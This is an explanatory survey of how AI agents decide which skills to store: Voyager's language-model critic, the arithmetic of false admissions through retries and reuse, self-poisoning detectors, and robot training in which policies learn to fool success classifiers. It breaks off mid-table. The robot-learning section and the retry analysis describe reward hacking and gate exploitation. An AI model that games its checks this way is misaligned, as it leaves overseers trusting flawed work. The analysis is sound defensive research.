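# Learned success detectors and language-model critics as gatekeepers of an agent's skill library

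## How an agent decides that a skill is good enough to keep

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by moving a robot arm, clicking through websites or writing and running code. In many recent agents, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, chooses the steps. These agents keep nothing from one task to the next unless their designers give them a way to store it. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new. A common remedy is to save procedures that worked and reuse them, which requires a way to decide whether a procedure worked. In robot learning, a trained classifier has often made that decision, and robot policies have learned to fool it. In language-model agents, another call to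 a language model often makes the decision, and it also approves some failures.

A skill is a saved procedure of this kind, like a recipe that a cook writes down after a good dinner, and a skill library is like the box of recipe cards. For a software agent, a skill may be a piece of code, a workflow, a page of written guidance or a trained policy (a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions). Jiang and colleagues define a skill formally as a tuple (C, π, T, R): a condition C under which the skill applies, a policy π that picks the actions, a termination condition T, and an interface R through which an agent or another skill can call it. On a recipe card, these would be the occasion, the steps, the sign that the dish is done, and the name at the top. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) distinguishes skills, which the agent itself proposes, revises and checks, from ordinary tools,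 which it receives ready-made. The idea has spread fast. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, which stops at the end of May 2026, 103 date from that year.

A success detector checks the record or result of an attempt to determine whether the task was done. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) showed video clips to a model that takes in both images and text, and asked it "Did the robot successfully…?", with the task filled in. In a game, engineers can often write the detector by hand. Elsewhere, as Du and colleagues point out, a detector may have to work out the position of objects from pixels, and success at some tasks, such as writing an entertaining story, is a matter of taste.

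A success classifier is a detector trained on labelled attempts. For example, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and returns a probability that the robot did the task. A critic is a language model asked whether an attempt succeeded. The two categories now overlap, since RoboJev is a general vision-language model with extra training, and other general-purpose models supplied labels for 10,216 of its 52,598 training episodes.

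An environment signal is evidence of success from the world the agent acts in, such as a test result, a database entry or, in daily life, the account balance after a bank transfer. Some critics use such signals, but others have little to go on except the agent's own report of what it did.

An admission gate is the rule that turns a detector's verdict into a decision to store a skill. For example, a gate might store a skill after two positive verdicts from the detector. Li treats the boundary between candidate and admitted skills as the most important one in a library's lifecycle, because agents can easily generate plausible candidates. A gate may also combine several detectors. The gate in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) checks a candidate's format, compares runs on held-out tasks, and asks a language model to look for fabricated or self-contradictory advice. A second gate then tests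 whether skills that passed individually cause harm when combined.

### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the agent that made the pattern familiar, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. It uses GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write JavaScript programs that control a character. *VoyagerVision* (2025) divides the system into a curriculum agent, an action agent and a critic agent, all of which are separate calls to GPT-4.

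In Voyager, a cycle begins when the curriculum agent proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, based on what the character carries and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far. Voyager retrieves the five stored skills whose descriptions best match the situation and adds them to the prompt of the action agent, which writes a program for the game to run. The run returns messages from the game controls, such as a notice that the character still needs two planks, and errors from the code interpreter, such as a failed call to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. The critic then decides whether the character has completed the task. If it has, Voyager stores the program, indexed by its description, and requests a new task. If not, the critic writes advice, and the action agent tries again with that advice, the old program, the messages and the errors in its prompt.

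Voyager allows a first program and up to three revisions per task. If all four fail, the task goes on a list of failures, and the curriculum agent may propose it again later.

The stored skills helped when Wang and colleagues put the character into a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all three runs, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three and needed 36 rounds.

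### What the critic had to go on

Voyager's critic receives the task, general suggestions on how to do it, and the character's state after the attempt: surroundings, time, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of known chests. It does not receive the program or the error messages. Because the game software provides an accurate text description of the state, the critic does not have to interpret images or rely on the agent's account of what it did.

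In one worked example in the critic's prompt, the task is to mine three wood logs and the inventory lists two oak logs and two spruce logs, so the critic should add them up and approve. Another example explains that mined iron ore appears in the inventory as raw iron. The critic mostly matches the wording of a task to a list of facts. Wang and colleagues call this step "self-verification", but it relies on a signal from the environment.

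They also kept to tasks that this signal could check. They instructed the curriculum agent, in its prompt, to avoid anything that the player's status cannot confirm, such as "Placing 4 torches", and excluded building, planting and trading tasks altogether. When the researchers wanted a house and a Nether Portal (a structure that leads to another region of the game), humans helped, in some cases by acting as the critic, because the available version of GPT-4 accepted only text. Surveys classify the system in different ways, each partly right. Li lists Voyager among the systems that check skills by execution tests, while Jiang and colleagues give its signal as "Self-verify".

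Wang and colleagues tested the critic's contribution by running Voyager without it. The character discovered 73% fewer distinct items, a larger drop than when they removed either of the other kinds of feedback. (The full system found 63 items in 160 rounds.) The drop reflects everything the critic did, and it is unknown how much is due to losing the critic's check on which programs enter the library. Without a critic, the variant spent four rounds on every task, even if the first program had already worked, and at that rate 160 rounds cover only forty tasks. It also lost the critic's advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, since the critic decides when to move on and when to try again. Their description of the variant does not specify which programs went into its library.

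### False admissions and false rejections

A sound skill does what its description says under the conditions it states. A gate can err by accepting an unsound skill or by rejecting a sound one.

| | The gate stores the skill | The gate keeps the skill out |
|---|---|---|
| **The skill is sound** | Correct admission: later tasks gain a working procedure | False rejection: the agent loses the work but can try the task again |
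| **The skill is unsound** | False admission: later tasks can reuse the fault | Correct rejection: the fault stays out of the library |

Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which a spider drops when it dies, as proof that the character had beaten a spider. This kind of error produces false rejections.

False admissions are harder to notice, since the critic judges one outcome and a skill has to work on many occasions. One stored function that Wang and colleagues print as an example, craftWoodenPlanks, has this problem. If the character has no log, the function mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the variable for the plank type stays empty and the crafting step fails. A run that started with a log would skip the faulty branch and pass the critic. The fault is small, since a second call would find the newly mined log, but the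 function is stored in the library as a working skill.

The critic's rules could also lead it to accept failed attempts. Under its prompt, a full hunger bar counts as proof that the character ate, and rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that it killed a zombie. Either could date from before the attempt, and the critic can't check because it receives no earlier state. Wang and colleagues say only that the critic fails occasionally, so it is unclear how often this led to a false admission. *OpenSkill* (2026) counts both false passes and false failures for a different system, which uses substitute tests in place of the true ones. The two sets of tests disagreed on 33 tasks, with the substitutes passing 25 failures and failing 8 successes. Two of the 25 outputs were entirely wrong.

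In Voyager, wrongly admitting a program can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A rejected program uses up at most four rounds, and the task can come up again. A faulty program that is admitted stays in use, because the published loop has no step for removing skills. The action agent is also prompted to reuse the supplied programs as much as possible and to write functions that can become parts of larger ones, so a single fault can spread to many later skills.

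This asymmetry has limits, though. Retrying helps only if the verdict can change, and a critic that does not recognize string as evidence of a killed spider may reject the next correct program too. The failed task also reaches the curriculum agent under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard", which discourages a second attempt. A persistent false rejection can therefore keep the agent from learning a whole branch of skills.

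A skill admitted by mistake can also be removed later. The system in *FlowEvo* (2026) compares episodes in which a skill guided the agent with episodes in which the system withheld it, and suppresses the skill if the comparison is unfavorable. When the experimenters flipped a fifth of the gate's labels at random, the agent's success rate on simulated household tasks fell by less than two percentage points. However, this correction takes time and evidence. In one run, the system suppressed a skill after 2 successes in 14 guided episodes, against 1 success in 3 without it. The skill had guided twelve failed episodes by then, and three comparison episodes are weak evidence that it was at fault.

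### Reward, stopping rule and gate

How much a detector's errors matter also depends on how the agent's designers use its verdicts. In robot learning the verdict often serves as a reward, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that the detector approves more often. Training will strengthen any behaviour the detector approves, even one that fails the task, because the algorithm has no separate measure of success. Robot researchers have run into this kind of exploitation. A detector's accuracy on a fixed set of recordings is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it. RoboJev reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on recordings of a robot model it had trained on, and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots new to its robot training. Chen lists rewards as one use for such a detector,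 alongside sorting recordings for human review and measuring finished policies, but did not test it with a policy training against it.

A detector used as a stopping rule can be less reliable, because its verdict decides only whether the agent should continue the current task. Feedback during a task has a longer history in robotics. The system in *Inner Monologue* (2022) passed reports from the environment to a robot's language-model planner as it worked, so that the planner could change course. OpenHands, a coding agent, now uses a critic to predict how likely a piece of work is to succeed, and the agent can automatically revise work that scores low. Its sample code sets the passing score at 0.7 and allows at most three iterations. A mistaken approval leaves one job unfinished and a mistaken refusal wastes a round, but neither affects the next task.

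When a critic acts as the gate to a skill library, its verdict also decides which skills later tasks inherit. Some of the optimization pressure on the critic returns even if no policy is trained against it. Voyager keeps revising a program until the critic approves or the rounds run out, so each extra round gives a faulty program another chance to pass, and the critic's advice steers the revisions toward whatever the critic checks. Voyager also uses the same yes-or-no verdict to end work on the task and to add the program to the library. A designer might want a stricter standard for adding programs, since a verdict good enough for moving on may be too weak for keeping a program indefinitely. Some later systems separate the two decisions. Li describes libraries that hold new skills as tentative or in quarantine, and one, PSN, that undoes a provisional change if success on three recent tasks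 drops by more than 20%.

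## What probability theory says about an imperfect gate

The quality of a skill library depends on its gate's error rates, how many candidates are sound to begin with, how often the agent may try again, and how much later skills build on earlier ones. A worked example with made-up round numbers shows how these factors combine.

### One verdict per candidate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and writes one candidate skill for each, and 40 of the candidates are sound. The gate passes 90% of sound candidates and 20% of unsound ones. The library then holds 36 sound skills and 12 unsound ones, so 75% of its skills are sound.

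Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. If a share p of the candidates is sound, and the gate passes sound candidates at rate t and unsound ones at rate f, the sound share of the library is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the form that *Odds Law* (2026) uses. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is sound by t/f. Here, it multiplies odds of 2 to 3 by 4.5, giving 3 to 1. One check can't raise the odds by more than a factor of t/f, no matter how the agent produced the candidate.

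Lowering f usually pays more than raising t. A gate that never rejected a sound skill would lift the sound share only from 75% to 77%, while halving f would lift it to 86%. The result also moves with the candidates. If the agent turns to harder tasks and only 10% of its candidates are sound, the same gate fills a library that is one-third sound. A critic's accuracy on a test set therefore says little about a library unless the two contain similar mixes of success and failure. (For a language-model critic, t and f may themselves get worse on harder tasks, since a model's ability to judge a task is tied to its ability to solve it.)

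### Several tries at each task

Voyager allows up to four programs per task, and many agents retry in a similar way. Whether these retries raise the share of faulty skills in the library depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

If every task is equally hard, retrying doesn't change the share of stored skills that are sound. For example, if each try at any task has a 40% chance of producing a sound candidate, allowing four tries instead of one raises the number of tasks on which the gate passes something from 48 to 93 out of 100, but 75% of what it stores is still sound. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, in general, the probability of ending with a correct answer is the chance that anything passes times the share of passing answers that are correct, and that extra tries raise only the first factor. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*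 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same property for systems that keep an intermediate result and build on it. The number of tries cancels out of its formula for the error rate among accepted results.

Tasks usually do differ, though. Suppose instead that the agent can do only 40 of the 100 tasks, and that its candidates are all sound for those 40 and all unsound for the other 60. One try per task gives the same 75% as before. Now suppose the agent gets up to four tries per task and the gate's errors are independent across tries. The gate rejects all four candidates for an impossible task with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so it stores an unsound skill for 59% of the impossible tasks. The three extra tries add about 4 sound skills and 23 unsound ones, and the sound share falls to 53%. With no limit on tries, the gate eventually stores a skill for every task, and the sound share falls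 to 40%, the same as with no gate.

The result of that calculation depends heavily on the gate's errors being independent. If they repeat exactly, so that every candidate for a task gets the same verdict, retrying adds nothing and the sound share stays at 75%.

When the errors are independent, the more often a skill is rejected before it passes, the less likely it is to be sound. In the example, 75% of the skills that pass on the first try are sound, compared with 27% on the second, 4% on the third and under 1% on the fourth. Voyager stores all of them in the same way, but a stricter gate could require more evidence after each rejection.

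Real tasks are less sharply divided than this, but a similar division does occur. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, has an average solve rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Iyengar calculates from the measured solve rates that the true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

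Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, applied this to a model that keeps generating programs until one passes a set of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output). They used the short test sets of two programming benchmarks as the gate and much longer test sets as the reference check. They showed that resampling cannot raise a model's accuracy above the probability that a program is correct given that it passes the short tests, however many samples the model draws. So if a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can never catch up by sampling more. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs also failed the longer tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut decimals down to whole numbers. It passed because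 the short tests contained only whole numbers, and an agent that stored it as a skill could later get wrong results from lists containing decimals.

The same researchers then drew 200 programs per problem, gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though extra tries carried no penalty of their own. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. How large the penalty should be for a skill library is an open question, but a wrong program that later tasks will call probably does more harm than a single wrong answer.

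To explain the low limits, Stroebl and colleagues treat each task as either easy or hard. In the version they fitted to one Llama model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% hard. Llama writes a correct program on 87% of tries at easy tasks and 13% of tries at hard ones, and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first try, a correct pass has probability 0.56 and a false pass 0.11. A rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. After two rejections, a false pass on the third try (0.21) is more likely than a correct one (0.15). The increase in false passes over repeated tries was steep for some real models and gradual for others, such as the Code Llama family, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

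*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in training data. A larger sampling budget gives wrong solutions to hard problems more opportunities to enter the retained set, although it does not change the probability that a given passing solution is wrong.

### Skills that call stored skills

If a new skill calls three skills picked at random from the library that is 75% sound, the probability that all three are sound is 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. After four tries per task, when the library is 53% sound, the probability is 0.53³ ≈ 0.15.

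Multiplying in this way assumes that the three parts are independent draws. If we know only that each part is sound with probability 0.75, the probability that all three are sound can be anywhere from 0.25, when no two faults ever occur together, to 0.75, when they always do. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the error rates. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general form, in which a chain of n accepted steps, each wrong with probability q, fails with probability at most nq.

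Liu and colleagues prove a stronger bound that does not need independence between steps. Suppose a system solves a task in N steps and, at each step, keeps the first result that passes a check. If at most a share α of newly accepted results is wrong whenever all earlier accepted results are correct, then the whole chain is correct with probability at least (1 − α)^N, times a second factor that accounts for the chance of running out of tries. Allowing more tries improves only the second factor. The assumption that replaces independence may be just as hard to meet, because the check must stay within the same error limit α after every correct sequence of earlier results.

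Under this bound, α must stay below 1.7% to guarantee at least a 95% chance that all parts of a three-part skill are sound. In the worked example, the gate would have to pass about 1% of unsound candidates instead of 20%.

Neither 0.42 nor 0.15 is the probability that the new skill works, because the skill may call a faulty part only in situations where the fault doesn't show, or a later step may repair an earlier error. Liu and colleagues exclude such repairs from their guarantee. The new skill must also pass the gate. If it is sound exactly when all its parts are, passing a fresh check at the original pass rates raises the probability that it is sound from 42% to 77%. Much of that gain disappears if the gate misses the same fault in the new skill that it missed in the part.

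### When one bad skill leads to another

A stored error can do more than spoil the tasks that call it. An agent that writes new skills with old ones in view may copy the error into a new candidate, which may then enter the library and serve as material in turn. Let R be the number of new unsound skills that one unsound skill leads to directly:

R = later reuses × chance that a reuse yields a new unsound candidate × chance that the gate admits it.

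With 5 reuses, a chance of 0.5 and a pass rate of 0.2, R is 0.5. Each bad skill leads on average to half a bad skill, so an original mistake produces an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2 bad skills, counting itself, before the line dies out. With four tries per task, the pass rate rises to 0.59 and R to about 1.5. Successive generations then average 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 bad skills, and the total after five generations is about 21, counting the original. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections, with the same threshold at 1.

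The table shows what happens to all four quantities as the designer allows more tries, under the assumptions made so far.

| Tries per task | Impossible tasks that put a skill in the library | Sound share of the library | Chance that three parts are all sound | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75% | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 65% | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 49% | 58% | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 59% | 53% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
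| 10 | 89% | 43% | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 40% | 0.06 | 2.5 |

R crosses 1 when the number of tries goes from two to three. The critic itself doesn't change at that point, so a designer who measured only its error rate on single candidates would not notice the crossing.

R is an average, so chance matters when there are few bad skills. If each of the five reuses produces a bad skill independently of the others, with the same probability, about one bad skill in three leaves no lasting line of descendants even at R = 1.5. R also describes growth in the number of bad skills, not in their share of the library. Sound skills help the agent write more sound ones, so a library can gain bad skills every week while its share of sound skills holds steady.

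### Where the assumptions give way

Independent errors hurt an agent that keeps writing new candidates but help one that checks the same candidate repeatedly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two practices, treating new candidates as a form of search and repeated checks as a way to strengthen a verifier. In the worked example, a majority vote over three independent verdicts would pass 97% of sound candidates and 10% of unsound ones, and 86% of the library would be sound after one try.

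Language-model judges do not make independent errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote cannot catch such answers, and it makes a frequent mistake about a given answer almost certain. Iyengar shows that, with unlimited candidates, more votes lower the share of correct answers among those that pass exactly when voting increases false passes by a larger factor than true passes. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

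Requiring a candidate to pass many different tests runs into the same difficulty. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) models a gate for releasing trained models, with 100 flawed candidates for every good one. Each test passes 30% of the flawed candidates and fails 5% of the good ones. If the tests are independent and a candidate must pass all of them, eight are enough to make 99% of the released models good. If the hidden scores behind the tests have a correlation of 0.3, the gate needs 74 tests to reach the same 99%. At 0.5 it needs 5,182, and it then passes fewer than one in ten good candidates. These figures are calculated from a model, not measured on real tests, but they show that underestimating the correlation can lead to using far too few tests.

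Separating the gate from the agent does not remove the correlation between their errors. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a gate independent if the agent cannot write to it, but they caution that the errors of agent and gate may still be correlated, a growing concern when language models write both. They also prove that, whatever the correlation, requiring candidates to pass a language-model judge as well as a deterministic test (such as a program that inspects a file) cannot increase false admissions and can only increase false rejections.

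A critic's errors across retries of the same task probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose the critic approves every attempt at 10% of the impossible tasks, and its other mistakes are independent and frequent enough that it approves 20% of all attempts at impossible tasks. With four tries per task, it then approves at least one attempt at 44% of the impossible tasks, which makes the library 60% sound and R equal to 1.1.

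The illustration also applies one pass rate to every unsound candidate on every task. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, a subset of problems with poor tests accounted for most of the false passes, so the average pass rate can be low even if the gate hardly filters on a few kinds of task. The illustration also leaves out differences between tries, which arise because advice from a critic such as Voyager's shapes each revision.

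The pass rate matters most for candidates that descend from a bad skill. That skill entered the library because the gate missed its fault. If a new candidate copies the fault, the gate may well miss it again, in which case the pass rate is close to 1 instead of 0.2, and R rises to 2.5 even without retries. If the fault has visible consequences in the new task, such as a missing item, the pass rate could just as well be lower than 0.2. Only experiments that follow a stored error through later tasks can show which case is typical, and they would also provide a measured value to replace the invented 0.5.

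Equal reuse is the least realistic of the assumptions, since agents retrieve skills by how well their descriptions fit the task. If one bad skill in ten is reused fifty times and the other nine are never reused, the average is still five reuses, and at a pass rate of 0.2 the average R is still 0.5. The nine unused skills lead to no new bad skills, but the popular one leads to five. If those five answer the same popular requests, they will be heavily reused too, and errors will multiply in that part of the library even though the average R is below 1.

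A designer can also limit reuse. A system that withdrew each bad skill after three reuses would keep R at 0.9 even with four tries per task. But bad skills are hard to notice that early, as the slow correction in FlowEvo showed.

### Self-poisoning in adaptive detectors

In the illustration, the gate's pass rates stay the same no matter how many bad skills the library holds. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses a system in which the stored items affect what gets in. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the data a system was built for, such as a holiday photograph sent to a program that reads invoices. Some adaptive detectors keep a bank of inputs that looked unusual and score new inputs partly by their resemblance to the bank, without anyone labelling the inputs. If the detector adds ordinary inputs to the bank by mistake,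 other ordinary inputs begin to look unusual, and more of them enter.

Balachandran tracks the bank's impurity ρ, the share of entries that do not belong there. Let q(ρ) be the expected share of errors among the next entries when the current impurity is ρ. Each batch then moves the impurity according to

new ρ = ρ + γ × (q(ρ) − ρ + noise),

where γ is the number of new entries divided by the new size of the bank. The bank gets dirtier as long as the new entries are dirtier than the bank. In the simplest case q(ρ) = a + bρ, with a ceiling at 1. The constant a is the error share with a clean bank, and the slope b measures how strongly existing errors produce further ones. If b is below 1, the impurity settles at a/(1 − b), or at 1 if that expression is larger than 1. If b is 1 or more, errors eventually take over the whole bank, however small a is. With a = 0.05, for example, the bank ends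 up 10% impure at b = 0.5, 50% impure at b = 0.9 and fully impure from b = 0.95 upward. The factor 1/(1 − b) is the same sum over generations that gave 2 in the illustration.

The straight-line form fitted well in 96 experimental settings that covered images, text and documents. The experiments give less support for the threshold at b = 1, because the fitted slopes lay between 0.93 and 0.96 and no setting crossed it. Banks still became more than 90% impure, and the breakdown by type of stream suggests that feedback was often not the main cause. When 1% of the inputs were truly unusual, a was 0.94 and b only 0.03. These detectors add a fixed fraction of every batch to the bank, so they add ordinary inputs when a batch contains nothing unusual. A skill library that had to store the best few candidates from every batch of attempts would have the same weakness.

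The remedy is to judge new inputs only against a frozen reserve, a set of ordinary inputs collected in advance that the detector never updates. A new input enters the bank only if it is more extreme than nearly everything in the reserve. This limits the expected number of wrong entries to about 0.62 per batch of 64 at Balachandran's settings, whatever the bank contains. Existing errors no longer make new ones more likely to be admitted, so the threshold disappears. In the main tests the impurity never exceeded 11.1%. Balachandran also shows that limiting the expected share of errors in each batch would not be enough, because a gate could meet the limit by admitting entries very rarely, even if every entry it admitted was wrong. However, the protected bank did not improve detection, so little was lost by restricting what entered it, whereas a skill library also has to be useful.

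The theorem concerns detectors that store examples. It would apply to agents that store procedures only under several conditions, one of which is that the gate's decisions depend on the library. They do if the critic receives stored skills as examples of good work, or if the agent builds its tests from stored functions. Voyager's critic receives neither, so Voyager doesn't have this particular feedback loop.

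A detector's inputs come from outside, but an agent uses its library to write new candidates, which creates a second feedback loop that the theorem does not cover. A frozen reserve would keep the gate's pass rates steady but would not break this loop. In the illustration, R exceeded 1 even though the pass rates never depended on the library. The share of sound candidates can also fall as the library gets worse. Suppose the unsound share rises linearly with the bad share of the library, from 60% when the library is clean to 90% when it is wholly bad. With one try per task and the same gate as before, the library would settle at 35% bad instead of 25%.

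The reserve would also have to stay representative. Its counterpart for skills would be a stock of known failures, and the guarantee would require future failures to resemble them. Balachandran found that a detector set to raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary inputs raised them on 19.4%, because the ordinary inputs had drifted from the older data used to set it. An agent's failures will probably change too as it moves on to new tasks or builds on faulty skills.

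Balachandran extends the guarantee to an adversary, but only one who controls just the truly unusual inputs, which belong in the bank anyway. The adversary must not be able to influence the ordinary inputs, which should be kept out. When an agent revises its work until a critic approves, or a training algorithm rewards that approval, the process favors failures that pass the gate, and the proof does not cover failures that have adapted in this way.

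## Robot training experiments in which policies fooled the success detector

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. When a success detector supplies that reward, the robot can learn to exploit the detector. Researchers have trained robots this way many times, and they could often check the detector's scores against a simulator's record of what the robot did or a person's judgement. Their experiments show how exploitation starts and which repairs have worked.

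### Rewards from a trained classifier

In the 2010s, a robot that learned from camera images usually needed extra equipment to tell whether it had succeeded. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, mention thermal cameras that tracked liquids and accelerometers that tracked the position of a door. A trained classifier does away with the equipment. The method has four steps:

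1. A person collects camera images in which the task is done, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and images in which it isn't.
2. A training algorithm fits a neural network to these labels. Given an image s, the network returns a probability of success, p(success | s).
3. The robot practises, and after each step the policy receives the reward log p(success | s).
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total reward, and the robot goes back to practising.

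If the reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's score, a score of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives about −4.6. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success. A classifier can also represent goals that no single picture captures, such as a book standing in any of several empty slots on a shelf.

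The problem arises from the interaction of steps 2 and 4. The classifier learned from a fixed set of images, and its training does not determine what it returns for images unlike them. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the robot reaches states that produce such images. If the classifier scores one of these states as a success, the policy earns reward for reaching it and learns to return. According to Singh and colleagues, a designer can prevent this in advance only by supplying failure images that cover the whole range of states the robot could reach, which is hardly possible with camera images.

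Hand-written rewards have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues trained a robot to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they trained one policy with a reward based only on the distance between its gripper and a target position. That policy moved the gripper in a straight line to the target and left the box undraped.

### Two repairs from 2018 and 2019

Fu and colleagues proposed the first repair, VICE (variational inverse control with events), in 2018. The user supplies only examples of success. Every state the policy visits during training serves as an example of failure, and the classifier trains alongside the policy. If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier and starts visiting it often, that state soon becomes common among the failure examples, and the classifier lowers its score.

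The obvious objection is that a policy that gets better at the task will put real successes among the "failures". VICE deals with this through the form of its classifier, which estimates the probability that a state s and action a came from the user's examples and not from the policy:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the learned term, which the policy receives as its reward. Because the formula already includes the policy's action probabilities, f should in theory end up equal to the log-probability of success. This only works if the user's examples represent success well, and the original method needed many of them, on the order of 50,000 images for tasks with camera input. Each update could use only new experience from the current policy, so the method also needed millions of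 steps of practice, which few real robots can complete.

Singh and colleagues reduced the amount of new robot data VICE needed by letting it learn from stored experience. They also added a second fix, in which the robot periodically asks a user for a label. At fixed intervals, it shows the user the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether the task is done. The labeled state becomes a new training example for the classifier.

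Singh and colleagues got poor results when they requested labels for the examples the classifier was least sure about, as labeling methods often do. Only a high-scoring state can be a false positive, and the policy is trained to seek high scores, so labeling the highest-scoring state is most likely to reveal a way of fooling the classifier that the policy has begun to learn. Their robot requested 25 to 75 labels per training run, or about one every 250 to 500 steps.

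They compared four versions on a real robot arm, with 80 success images for each task.

| Task | Practice time | Questions, where used | Fixed classifier | Questions alone | VICE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

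Each success rate comes from ten trials. VICE and user queries each failed completely on one task when used alone, but together they solved all three. They complement each other because VICE supplies many examples of failure, while a "yes" from the user adds a new kind of success to a small set of examples.

The zeros for the fixed classifier are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem. In simulation, Singh and colleagues also trained policies on a correct reward, given only for true success. On the task of opening a cabinet door, the fixed classifier and the correct reward both failed in all but one run. A policy can fail even with a correct reward if it almost never reaches the goal by chance, so some of the benefit of the repairs may have come from better guidance rather than less exploitation.

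A user also has to be available throughout the training run to answer questions, and that user sees only a camera image. If the image hides the gap between a gripper and a cup, the user may approve the same false success as the classifier, and the label will then reinforce the error.

### False positives do more damage than false negatives

Both repairs mainly target false positives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false positives and false negatives by corrupting a correct reward. They trained a simulated robot arm to move its tip to a target position, randomly changing a share of the negative rewards to positive in some runs and a share of the positive rewards to negative in others. The arm still learned the task at very high rates of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives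 rose.

Lin and colleagues explain the difference by how each error affects learning. A false positive encourages the policy to return to a state that does not achieve the goal. A false negative withholds the reward in one successful state, but the policy can still learn, though perhaps more slowly, from the successful states that are rewarded.

Part of the asymmetry probably comes from how rare success is. Suppose that one state in a hundred meets the goal. If the detector misses a tenth of the successes, the rewards it does give are still correct. If it instead rewards a tenth of the failures, false rewards outnumber true ones by about ten to one. The same effect filled a skill library with unsound skills when few candidates were sound.

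The errors in this experiment were random, so no particular state reliably produced a false reward that the policy could learn to seek. False positives harmed training only by obscuring the true reward signal. A detector that makes the same mistake every time also lets the policy learn to exploit that mistake.

Lin and colleagues then built a reward with no false positives, which the robot receives only if its observation matches the goal observation exactly. Two camera images are almost never identical, so the robot would almost never earn this reward in ordinary training. They therefore relabelled past attempts, treating the observation the robot ended with as its goal. With this reward, policies did about as well as policies trained on the true state, including on a task in which the robot pushes a rope into a given shape. The method suits goals that one image can define, but does not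 carry over easily to a goal such as "the book is in any free slot".

### General-purpose reward models

The classifiers from 2018 and 2019 each learned a single task. Two projects from 2026 instead trained vision-language models to score robots on tasks that were not in the models' training data.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, started from large public collections of robot videos, nearly all of which show successes. To get failures, they kept the videos and changed the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Language models wrote the new instructions and checked the scores, which run from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). They trained the RoboReward models,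 which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples.

The smaller model's accuracy depended on the invented failures. On a benchmark of 2,831 videos whose scores people had verified, its scores were off by 0.85 points on average. When Lee and colleagues left out the invented failures and trained it on the successes plus one collection of natural failures, the average error rose to 1.45 points, though it stayed about the same on new videos from that collection. The model had evidently learned about one kind of robot from the natural failures, but little about the others.

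The larger model had an error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models on the benchmark. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used both models to provide rewards on a real robot arm, and compared them with a person who rewarded each success by hand.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
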